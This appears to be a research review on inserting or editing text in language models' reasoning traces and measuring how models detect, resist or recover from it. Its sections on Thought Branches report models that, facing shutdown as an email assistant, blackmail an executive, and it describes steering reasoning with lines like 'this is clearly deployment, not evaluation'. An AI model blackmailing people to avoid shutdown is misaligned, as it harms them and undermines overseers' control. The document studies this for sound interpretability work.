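A model continuing from its own trace has written all of the earlier reasoning, but a forced prefix adds a fact that the model failed to mention. If the model ignores this unfamiliar sentence, the measured effect shrinks, and if a strange control prefix disrupts the model's reasoning, the effect looks larger than it is.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call text on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point in the trace, and off-policy if not. By this definition, even a model's own sentence can be off-policy when someone moves it into a different trace.

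### Less certain predictions

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers to 20 prompts, written by itself and four other models. Its next-token predictions had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The other four models also had the lowest entropy on their own answers, so the cause isn't just that Llama writes unusually predictable text. Overall, G. and Lindsey reported that entropy was three to four times higher on off-policy text. The gap was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

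Part of the explanation is how surprising each word is to the model. The surprise $S$ of a token is minus the log of the probability the model gave it. If $H$ is the entropy just before the token and $\Delta H$ the change just after it, then roughly

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

For tokens that the model samples itself, $S$ equals $H$ on average, so the first term averages zero. A run of unlikely words makes this term positive and pushes entropy up. In a chat format, $\beta$ is strongly negative, so the model normally becomes more certain as it begins its reply, but a handwritten prefix can counteract this effect.

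The effect also appears when the model wrote the words itself, but for a different prompt. G. and Lindsey took the opening "Haggis is" from Llama's answer to a request to describe haggis and used it to start the answer to "Think of a food". The rest of the answer had higher entropy than when the same opening followed the original request, and the same happened with all seven other topics they tried. They conclude that a model prefilled with a desirable reasoning trace is in an unfamiliar state and does not behave as it naturally would.

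A surprising forced prefix probably makes sampled answers vary more. If a model nearly always gives the same wrong answer, this variation could raise its recovery rate whatever the prefix contains. A control accounts for this effect only if it is about as surprising as the forced prefix. In the middle of a question about time zones, a sentence about rugby is probably more surprising than a sentence about clocks.

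### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues tested whether off-policy sentences have weaker effects than on-policy ones. Four open-weight reasoning models played an email assistant that is about to be shut down and discovers that the executive responsible is having an affair. The models sometimes resort to blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might deter this, such as expressions of doubt, ethical concerns or alternative plans. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from other models or from the same model's other traces. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers sampled many possible next sentences from the model itself and kept those with the intended meaning.

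The off-policy sentences had small and unstable effects, with most changes in the blackmail rate close to zero. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. The results were similar in a whistleblowing scenario and when the positions in the trace were random.

They also compared the text just before and after each insertion, and repeated this on mathematics problems:

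| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled on the spot | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

(In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan.)

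In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones, but they hardly changed the final outcome. One reason may be that the plan can change in either direction. In one example, the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?" turned the model from a technical solution towards exposing the executive's affair.

For mathematics, the handwritten sentences changed the plan most often and had no effect least often. This result matters more for error attribution than the blackmail result, because most prefix tests use questions with a right answer. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context than changes to a strategy do.

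The sentence's origin also may not explain the difference. A model's predictions depend only on the text, not on who wrote it, so the resampled sentences must have worked better because of what they said. One of them, "However, that's speculative", referred to the speculation just before it, while a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere. The comparison may therefore be partly between specific and vague doubts. Macar and colleagues also gave an agent access to the model's token probabilities and had it write sentences. These still had less effect than resampled ones, so making the words more probable was not enough to match them.

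Another experiment shows that a model can follow off-policy text for a long time. A 14-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion. The researchers chose 40 traces in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the questions and prefilled the same model's thinking section with growing portions of each trace. The more of the trace the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. The reasoning was biased, but each step was plausible enough that the model did not immediately abandon it.

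### When random insertion works better

*Thought Editing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, seems to contradict the blackmail result. It compares three ways of steering a model while it reasons, across five settings that include the same blackmail scenario:

- **Targeted substitution** replaces a telltale phrase with a prepared one.
- **Random insertion** adds the prepared text at arbitrary points, about a tenth of the trace apart.
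- **On-policy resampling** regenerates the text until the telltale phrase is gone, with up to ten attempts.

Random insertion generally worked best, and on-policy resampling was ineffective in all five settings.

Differences in method explain more of the conflict between the two studies than differences in measurement, since both count how often the model ends up behaving in a certain way. Macar and colleagues used resampling to find a sentence with a new meaning, such as one expressing doubt about the plan. *Thought Editing* used it only to remove words, which in the blackmail setting included "leverage" and "pressure". A model already planning blackmail can describe the same plan without those words, and the post reports that resampling mostly produced different phrasings of the same behaviour.

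Macar and colleagues found the same tendency when they removed sentences. They call a sentence resilient if its content keeps coming back after they resample it. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds, but planning statements resisted removal. To measure a sentence's importance, they therefore extended the *Thought Anchors* measure to count only continuations in which nothing similar ever returns:

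$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid \forall j \ge i:\ T_j \not\approx S_i)\ \big\|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

Planning statements scored highest, but part of that score comes from the filter, because a continuation that never mentions a plan for blackmail again is unlikely to end in blackmail.

The inserted texts also differed. Many of the sentences in *Thought Branches* are mild questions, such as "But is that ethical?" *Thought Editing* uses flat assertions, such as "So this is clearly deployment, not evaluation", and can repeat them several times in one trace. Repetition can matter, as in one example where the model reasoned past the first edit and changed course only after the second.

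The aims also differ. Researchers can use whatever works to steer a model, including repetition, but not to measure what one sentence contributes. The post doesn't describe a condition in which neutral text was inserted equally often, so it doesn't show how much of the steering came from the content. A direct comparison would insert the same sentence once, at the same point, by both methods, and neither study did this. A forced fact is usually a single sentence, as in *Thought Branches*, and asserts something definite, as in *Thought Editing*.

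### Noticing an insertion and resisting it

Wang and colleagues measured how often models recognise inserted text. They wrote 1,527 harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, so that a change of answer would not simply reflect safety training. They kept the choices on which a model gave the same answer to seven rephrasings, then inserted an argument for one of the options into the model's thinking, the start of its answer or an earlier turn.

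The two recorded outcomes were detection and resistance. A model detects the insertion if, when asked afterwards, it says that some of the text was not its own. It resists the insertion if its final position differs from the one in the inserted text.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected inserted text that argued against its preference with a balanced accuracy of 55–68%, depending on where the text was inserted. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on altered and unaltered text, so guessing would give 50%. Opus 4.5 flagged only 9–35% of the insertions, but it never flagged its own text. With the most helpful instructions that Wang and colleagues tried, it detected 95% of the insertions into its thinking.

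Detection and resistance often came apart. For Opus 4.5, the figures were:

| Place of the insertion | Flagged it but followed it | Resisted it but did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Across models, the rate of flagging inserted thinking was almost uncorrelated with the rate of resisting it ($r = 0.08$). Anthropic's models were much more likely to flag the thinking when another model had rephrased it, but rephrasing barely changed resistance. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text went against the model's preference.

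G. and Lindsey found a similar separation inside Llama. They asked the model whether its answer had been prefilled, and replaced the stored internal values for the user's question with those from a different question. This could reverse the model's report even when they made the replacement after the answer was finished. The part of the change that represents surprise had no influence on the report, so the model seems to report prefills through a different mechanism from the one behind the rise in entropy.

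An experimenter can't establish that a prefix was harmless by asking the model whether it noticed anything. The absence of a spontaneous remark is even weaker evidence. In a test of 14 models on ordinary conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 was fairly good at identifying replaced turns when asked, but the models almost never mentioned them when simply told to continue.

A model may resist a forced prefix containing a corrective fact more than it resists a neutral control, because the fact, unlike the control, counts against the answer the model would have given. This would make the fact look less useful than it is. The problem is probably smaller for facts than for preferences, because a true statement about clock changes gives the model a reason to change its answer, while it has no reason to abandon a preference for indie games.

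A brief literature search found no results on prefill detection for models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 reports that it is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, but susceptibility here means whether a prefill can lead the model into bad behaviour, not whether the model recognises the prefill.

### Correct help that does not help

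Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested how 15 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters handle reasoning they did not write. Their guidability test used problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They started the model's thinking with the first 20–80% of a stronger model's reasoning and let it continue from there. On the mathematics problems that were hard for all the models tested, no model succeeded more than 9.2% of the time.

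When each model had its own set of hard problems, the average success rate was 26.7%, but 18.6% of the openings already contained the correct answer. Li and Goyal found that models often rejected the answer even when it was in the opening, and went on to reason incorrectly. The scores also include any problems that a plain rerun would have solved, so the guidance may have helped even less than they suggest.

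This result shows that a model may not use correct text in its thinking section. In a test for mapping errors, any fact the model ignores will look like one it couldn't apply. A short fact might not fail in the same way, since the first fifth of a long trace may contain little more than a restatement of the problem and a few false starts. In the study by Lee, Kang and colleagues, hints written for the specific problem helped far more than unrelated ones.

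In the recoverability test, researchers took problems a model had solved, cut off its reasoning trace at some point and inserted the opening of its own reasoning about a different problem. On mathematics problems that all 15 models could reliably solve, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest, recovered 98.4% of the time, while AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 at ordinary mathematics, recovered 33.4% of the time.

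The inserted text closely resembles a control that Ballon and colleagues used, which was the trace for another question. Comparing models is especially risky with this control, because it barely affects some models and derails others two-thirds of the time.

Insertions at the start of the trace, where many experimenters put a forced prefix, reduced recovery the most. Li and Goyal suspected that models need to restate the question first. When they kept the first paragraph of the model's own trace and inserted the distraction after it, average recovery rose above 83.5% for all but two models.

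### Wrong steps that models repair

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) found that most models recovered from nearly all changes to their reasoning. The study took correct traces from nine open-weight models, cut them at five points and changed the text in seven ways. The changes included a correct step by another model, a paraphrase, a passage from Wikipedia, a wrong step and an invented mathematical fact. Each model then continued its altered trace eight times. In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations were correct on nearly all problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst.

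These results look better than the recoverability results, partly because the insertions were smaller. Von Recum and colleagues usually changed a single step, while Li and Goyal inserted a fifth of another trace. QwQ-32B scored near the maximum in Von Recum and colleagues' study but recovered only 79.7% of the time in Li and Goyal's.

When a test inserts a mistake into a reasoning trace to see whether a step matters, a correct final answer is ambiguous. The step may have been irrelevant, or the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Telling these apart requires examining what the model wrote after the mistake.

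Models often repair text by expressing doubt, with phrases such as "Wait" or "let me check". In unaltered traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after irrelevant or wrong insertions and slightly after correct ones. In one example, a model responded to a correct step with "Wait", checked it and then accepted it. Doubt returned to its usual level within about five sentences.

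An irrelevant control may therefore provoke more checking than a relevant fact does. On a failed question, that checking could find the original mistake, so the control would recover more answers than neutral text should. The checking also takes tokens. A Wikipedia passage lengthened the reasoning by at least 53% on average in every model, and under a tight token limit this could turn the advantage into a disadvantage. (The length figures for one model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, are hard to interpret. Its traces grew to about five times their length even after a correct step, so something other than the inserted content was probably responsible.)

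When another model paraphrased the trace so far, the share of doubtful sentences instead fell to about 7% and stayed low as the original model continued. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including introducing wrong steps. Having a language model tidy up a trace before reusing it may remove the hesitations that lead the original model to check its work.

The accuracy figures also include some regression to the mean, because the study chose problems that every model had solved in a single attempt.

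### The effect on a recovery rate

Suppose a model would answer 70% of its failed questions correctly if it used a missing fact, and 15% if it didn't. The fact is then worth 55 points. With invented numbers, the measured effect could be quite different:

| What the model does | Forced prefix | Control | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the fact, and the control is harmless | 70% | 15% | 55 points |
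| Passes over the fact in 40% of runs | 48% | 15% | 33 points |
| Passes over the fact in 40% of runs, and rechecks its work after the control | 48% | 25% | 23 points |
| Always uses the fact, but the control derails it | 70% | 5% | 65 points |

A plain rerun would help show that the control had changed the recovery rate, but not that the model had ignored the fact. For that, experimenters have to read the continuations and count how often the model builds on the fact, questions it or never mentions it again. Comparing only the runs that used the fact could bias the result, because the model may use it more readily on easier questions.

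### Precautions

Sampling the prefix from the model itself, as Macar and colleagues recommend, removes most of the difference between the prefix and what the model would normally write. The experimenter samples many next sentences at one point in the trace and keeps those that state the fact. This works only if the model sometimes states it. If 1% of samples do, the experimenter needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of getting at least one. The method is therefore hardest to use on the most complete retrieval errors, where the model rarely or never produces the fact. Resampling also needs its own control, such as other sentences that the model wrote at the same point without the fact.

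If the prefix has to be handwritten, keeping the model's first paragraph and inserting the fact after it probably helps, given Li and Goyal's results. The experimenter should check that paragraph first, because it may already contain the mistake, which is why Li and Goyal left it out of their guidability test. The experimenter can also compare how probable the model finds the forced and control prefixes. A large difference suggests the model may treat them differently, but similar probabilities don't guarantee similar treatment, as the sentences written with access to token probabilities showed.

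Wang and colleagues recommend making prefills more realistic and reporting detection and resistance separately. Insertions that imitated examples of the model's own writing were harder to detect, while warning the model about possible prefills led to more false alarms. Their software had also added hidden tags to some messages when reloading them, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it had not written the text. The tags were visible only in the raw request, so it helps to inspect the exact text that reaches the model under both prefixes.

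## Whether the written trace is where the error arises

A prefix test assumes that the model uses the contents of its reasoning trace to reach its answer. If it doesn't, an experimenter who writes the clock change into the London trace may be correcting text that had little to do with the mistake. Researchers have investigated this assumption by damaging correct traces, reading failed ones, and measuring or changing a model's internal values.

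### Ignoring, correcting or following a damaged step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started from questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They changed one step, cut off everything after it and had the model continue. On school mathematics problems they changed a number or an operation. On the other questions they inserted a false claim, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. They then sorted 21,238 continuations by whether the model ignored the change, corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer:

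| Questions | Normal accuracy | Ignored the change | Corrected it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model followed damaged steps more often on questions that were harder for it. The same pattern appears within MMLU, where every question has four options. The model followed damaged steps 7.5% of the time on high-school psychology questions and 53.7% of the time on a set of questions about world facts.

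The split between ignoring and correcting is much less reliable. A language model assigned these labels, and when Jia and Mu varied its instructions, the share of right answers it labelled "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89%. Two annotators who labelled 500 continuations agreed 97.4% of the time, and they classed many of the model's "corrections" as ignoring. The rate of following is more stable because it depends on whether the final answer is wrong, but scoring mistakes inflated it for the hard reasoning tasks. In a random sample from those tasks, the annotators counted 24% as following, compared with 44% in the original labels. They counted 15% for MMLU and none for school mathematics, so the pattern remains but is weaker.

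Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty, and only 0.8% to the kind of change. The 0.8% probably understates how much the kind of change matters. On multi-step arithmetic, which they rank as the hardest level, the model followed an altered number 64.5% of the time but a false claim only 18.6% of the time. That 18.6% is well below the average for hard reasoning tasks, so multi-step arithmetic looks hardest only when the change affects the calculation.

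Training also affects how often a model follows a damaged trace. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 normally solved only 20.2% of the hard reasoning tasks, yet it followed the damaged trace in just 16.8% of cases, much less often than we would expect from the tasks' difficulty alone. Many prefix tests use reasoning models like this one.

A prefix test is hard to interpret when a model's answer doesn't depend on its written steps. If the forced prefix doesn't help, the model may not have used it, which looks the same as a mapping error. If the prefix does help, the model can use the fact, but its original answer may still not have come from the written steps. For example, a model might arrive at 5 p.m. as soon as it reads the London question, then write an addition that ends in that answer.

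An experimenter could check for this by damaging the failed trace as well. Suppose the trace contains "London is five hours ahead" and the experimenter changes "five" to "six":

| | The answer becomes 6 p.m. | The answer stays 5 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| **The clock-change fact corrects the answer** | The written reasoning probably produced the error, and the fact was missing from it | The model can use the fact, but the error may have arisen outside the written reasoning |
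| **The fact does not correct the answer** | The written reasoning matters, but the model lacks something else or can't apply the fact | The model may not be using the text, so the test shows little about retrieval or mapping |

Jia and Mu's results don't fill in this table, because they used only questions that the model had answered correctly. In their tests, a model that ignores a damaged step returns to the right answer, but on a question it normally fails, it may return to a wrong one. They found that the model follows the text more often on questions it finds hard, which is mildly reassuring because those make up most of the questions it fails. The two tests can still disagree, because damaging a correct trace tests whether the text is necessary for the answer, while forcing a prefix tests whether it is sufficient.

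Repeated information can also hide a step's influence. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls a step "decorative" if changing it has little effect on the answer. To account for repetition, the paper alters numbers in the surrounding context as well as in the step being tested.

### Whether an edit changes how the model works

The right-hand column of the London table is less certain than it appears, because a model may ignore a changed step only because the step looks wrong. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a master's project at Brown University, tested this with gpt-oss-20b on sums of two three-digit numbers. The traces had a fixed form in which, for 111 + 435, the model adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. The researchers changed a digit in one step and checked what the model wrote next. Averaged over the steps, the next number matched the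 change 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered version about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

Taken alone, these figures suggest that the model often doesn't depend on its written steps. To see whether the edit itself was responsible, Kang, Musker and colleagues controlled the model's attention pattern, which determines how much it draws on each earlier token. They did this for the second addition in the trace:

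| Attention pattern | Next number matched the altered digit |
|---|---|
| Left free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Copied from undamaged runs on other sums | 73.3% |
| Copied from damaged runs on other sums | 14.7% |

The control in the last row shows that copying an attention pattern doesn't by itself make the model follow the altered digit. The model apparently detects an error and relies less on that digit, so in an ordinary run it may depend on this step far more than the 21.1% suggests.

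The 73.3% does not directly measure what happens in ordinary runs either, because copying the attention pattern also stops the model from attending elsewhere to find the right number, as it might normally do. Most of the other steps showed a weaker effect, and gpt-oss-20b may be able to add three-digit numbers without writing anything.

The model's free continuations are ambiguous too. Of the 60 that the researchers read, the model openly corrected the error in 73.3% and followed it to a wrong sum in 3.3%. In the rest, it reached the right sum without acknowledging the error. For instance, after an edit changed "252 + 100" to "252 + 500", the model subtracted 325 in one trace to reach the correct 427. That 325 is hard to explain unless the model already had the answer. An open correction may come from ordinary checking or from a mismatch with an answer the model already had.

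A comparison on another task found the opposite bias. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, had Qwen3-4B follow chains of two to six invented facts and write down each intermediate result. They changed a result either by editing the text or by activation patching, which inserted internal values from a run where that step had a different result. Text editing produced the final answer that should follow from the change 88.2% of the time, and patching did so 76.9% of the time. The gap was about 20 percentage points for the shortest chains and 7 for the longest.

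Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model depends on its written steps. But some of the gap between text editing and patching may come from patching being too weak. Even when they patched the underlying fact in the prompt, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time. A patch partway through the model also leaves the original token in the earlier layers. The overstatement is therefore probably smaller than the gap suggests.

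The two tasks differ in how easily the model can notice and reject an edit. gpt-oss-20b can easily check a three-digit sum and has learned to question its own work. Qwen3-4B was following a strict format ("Step 1", "Step 2"), which leaves little room to reconsider. A model is probably less likely to reject a true fact in a forced prefix than an inserted error, though it may still resist a fact that counts against its answer.

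### Failures that a reader can and cannot diagnose

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* examines 697 traces in which models were asked how many identical items a list contained and gave a wrong count or none. In 434 of them, the visible reasoning did not lead to the returned number. Some traces described careful checking but contained no counting. Others stated a number at the start and then produced checks that agreed with it.

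Correct answers could be just as unsupported by the written reasoning. One model stopped counting at 93, then wrote that it would "settle on 198", which was correct. Of 80 correct answers on lists longer than the model could usually count, 30 had no actual counting in the trace.

Some of the 434 traces are not evidence of hidden computation. Some ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. For some hosted models, the researchers had only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out the counting. They also used a language model to help classify the traces. Still, looking for the first mistake in these traces would often have revealed nothing that explained the answer.

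A prefix test would also have trouble with counting identical items, because a prefix such as "60 items so far" doesn't tell the model where to resume. The only useful thing to supply is the total, which is the answer. Tasks of this kind become much easier when each step has a name. Claude Sonnet 5 could count reliably only up to 89 items, but it could follow a chain of about 300 links of the form "this word points to that word". A trace can record the links in such a chain, and a prefix could supply a missing one.

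Even where the steps are ordinary mathematics, a failed trace may contain no error that can be located. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) searched the failed traces of a model that solved 27.8% of its problems on average. The search located a false equation in only 32.9% of the failures, and in about half of those the false equation was the first step. At most 16% of the failures therefore had a correct beginning to preserve. Telling the model what kind of error it had made corrected 18.5% of 1,068 failures, compared with 15.1% for a retry without this information.

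Reading worked much better in chemistry. In *ChemExplain*, Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave models a drawing of a molecule or reaction, an observed effect, and four possible explanations. A chemist read the wrong responses to 600 questions and sorted them into three types. In a perception error, the model misread the drawing. In a knowledge error, it lacked the relevant chemistry. In an attribution error, which is close to a mapping error, it read the drawing correctly and knew the chemistry but chose the wrong feature as the cause.

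The researchers then tested these labels by adding information to the prompt and asking again. They either described the structural features in the drawing, explained the chemistry behind each option, or did both, without indicating which option was best. The table shows the share of errors corrected:

| Model and label | Errors | Plain rerun | With structure | With chemistry | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
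| GPT-5.4, perception | 10 | 20% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4, knowledge | 30 | 17% | 23% | 70% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4, attribution | 100 | 14% | 17% | 16% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, perception | 60 | 15% | 70% | 17% | 77% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, knowledge | 90 | 13% | 18% | 66% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, attribution | 150 | 12% | 15% | 14% | 16% |

Each kind of help corrected the errors it was meant to correct and barely affected the others. The two kinds are therefore good controls for each other, since both lengthen the prompt and discuss all four options. GPT-5.4 made only ten perception errors, but the pattern was the same for Qwen3-VL-8B, where the numbers were larger.

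The result supports the labels for perception and knowledge, but it doesn't show where in the reasoning the information went missing, because the help was in the prompt. The evidence for the attribution error label is weaker, namely that nothing helped. An experimenter can't test that label directly by supplying the missing step, because naming the responsible feature would give away the answer. Bad answer keys are unlikely to explain most of these errors, since at least five of eight chemists chose the official answer on 90 of GPT-5.4's 100 attribution errors.

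Reading may have worked here because the prompt told the models to discuss the structural features before answering, so a misread feature would appear in the text. When a model misjudges the length of a list, the trace need not show the mistake. A visible error also may not be what caused the bad result, as in the translation traces where removing flagged errors rarely improved the result. A label assigned by reading is therefore best treated as a prediction about which help will work. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) takes this approach with coding agents. It traces a defect in the code back to false claims in the reasoning, corrects those claims during the run, and checks whether the code improves.

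### Token probabilities in place of reading

The probabilities a model gave to the tokens in a failed trace also contain information that a reader of the trace can't see. In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) compared these probabilities with those from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, saved before its reasoning training. They measured how widely the two disagreed across the trace, whether the disagreement was concentrated at one point, and how much probability the model gave to other tokens where the disagreement was greatest.

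They used these measurements to choose how to correct each failure. A plain rerun draws from the same probabilities, so the most likely token at each step stays the most likely. Mixing in the earlier checkpoint can change that. With $z_S$ for the scores the trained model gives to possible next tokens and $z_A$ for the earlier checkpoint's scores, the mixture is

$$z = 0.7\,z_S + 0.3\,z_A$$

The measurements partly distinguished failures that were bad luck from other failures, since reruns corrected 65.1% of the problems in one group and only 39.6% in another. But choosing an intervention by these measurements was no better overall than rerunning, with success rates of 37.3% and 37.2% on 1,423 failed problems.

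The paper emphasises a gain of 12.2 percentage points on 528 of these problems. The researchers selected problems where a rerun usually failed and at least one other intervention did better by five points or more, which they could know only after trying every intervention. Their rule never chooses a rerun, so this selection favoured it. On the remaining problems, the rule did 7.2 points worse than rerunning.

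The study also provides little evidence that the error arises at the point of greatest disagreement. In the Qwen3 models, mixing in the earlier checkpoint at a random position worked 6.9 points better than at the detected position, though in a distilled model the detected position was better by 11.4 points. The study's title includes "(But Not by Reading Them)", but its main comparison doesn't include a person or model that reads the traces. The measurements might help an experimenter set aside failures that a rerun would correct, but they don't identify a missing fact.

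### Changing the state just before the answer

A retrieval error can occur without any written reasoning. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a language model with 410 million parameters on the capitals of invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". Afterwards, the model almost always gave the right capital after "The capital of X is" but never did after "- Capital of X:". It had stored the capitals but couldn't retrieve them from the second wording.

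They then took the difference between the model's internal states after "The value of X is" and "The value of X:", and added it to the model's state at the last token before the answer in the failing request. Accuracy rose from 0.000 to 0.921. The added direction came from prompts that never mention capitals, so it is unlikely to have carried the answers. Replacing the whole state with the one from the successful wording raised accuracy to 0.963, while a random state of the same size did not raise it at all. Replacing the successful wording's state with the one from the failing request lowered accuracy from 0.997 to 0.023.

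Rewording the failing request to end in "is" raised accuracy to 0.948. Here, changing the text and changing the model's internals lead to the same conclusion that the model had stored the fact but the original request failed to retrieve it.

The rewording also reveals a confound in prefix tests. The word "is" corrected nearly all the errors, though it contains no fact about any country. If a forced prefix ends in "is" and its control ends in a colon, the experimenter could mistake an effect of the last word for an effect of the supplied fact. Across 16 wordings, accuracy was 0.02 when only the last word matched the training sentence and 0.97 when the last four words did. Adding thirty tokens of unrelated text before the request did not change which wordings worked. Matching the last few words of the two prefixes may therefore matter more than matching their total length.

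The effect is probably weaker in widely used models, which were trained on facts stated in many forms. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the same kind of invented facts, completed 60.3% of the list-style requests before any intervention.

Measurements that only read a model's internal information can mislead in the same way as a trace, because the model may not use what a researcher can read. A classifier that Jia and Mu trained on Gemma's internal values detected with 86.2% accuracy whether the model would follow a damaged step. But changing the model along a direction found this way had no effect, and a stronger change along eight directions altered the outcome in only 14 of the 57 cases where the model had followed the damage.

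The counting study found something similar in six open-weight models. The researchers could read the running count from each model's internal values, but changing that count at the last token almost never changed the answer. Replacing the internal values for the last several items did change the answer in some models. In gpt-oss-20b, it set the count to the expected value in 10 of 13 cases.

When a hidden-state probe finds a fact in a model that answered wrongly, the model may have retrieved the fact and failed to apply it, or it may hold the fact in a form it never uses. This ambiguity weakens some of the evidence for mapping errors. Patching in the analogy study is stronger evidence on this point because it changed the answers.

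Written reasoning can also override an internal error. In another part of the counting study, Gemma 4 26B had to track objects as they swapped places. Transplanting internal values from a different sequence of swaps changed many of the answers it gave without reasoning. With reasoning turned on, the model went back over the swaps in the prompt and undid the transplant's effect in 38 of 39 cases. An error found without reasoning may therefore disappear when the model reasons, so a diagnosis made in one mode may not apply to the other.

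### Claims that need more than a prefix test

Claims about how the original error arose need evidence beyond a recovery rate:

| Claim | Evidence to add to the prefix test |
|---|---|
| The model had stored the fact but didn't retrieve it | Success with another wording, or an internal change that doesn't carry the answer |
| The written reasoning produced the wrong answer | A change to the failed trace that changes the wrong answer in the expected way |
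| An error that a reader found caused the failure | A correction of that error, compared with an equally large change elsewhere in the trace |
| The model retrieved the fact but didn't apply it | Signs of the fact in the trace or internal values, and an intervention on its use that corrects the answer |

Researchers can collect all of this for open-weight models. For hosted models with hidden reasoning, they can still add information to the prompt and compare the result with a plain rerun, as Chen, Baker and colleagues did with GPT-5.4. This comparison doesn't show whether the model left the information out of its hidden reasoning or included it and failed to use it later.
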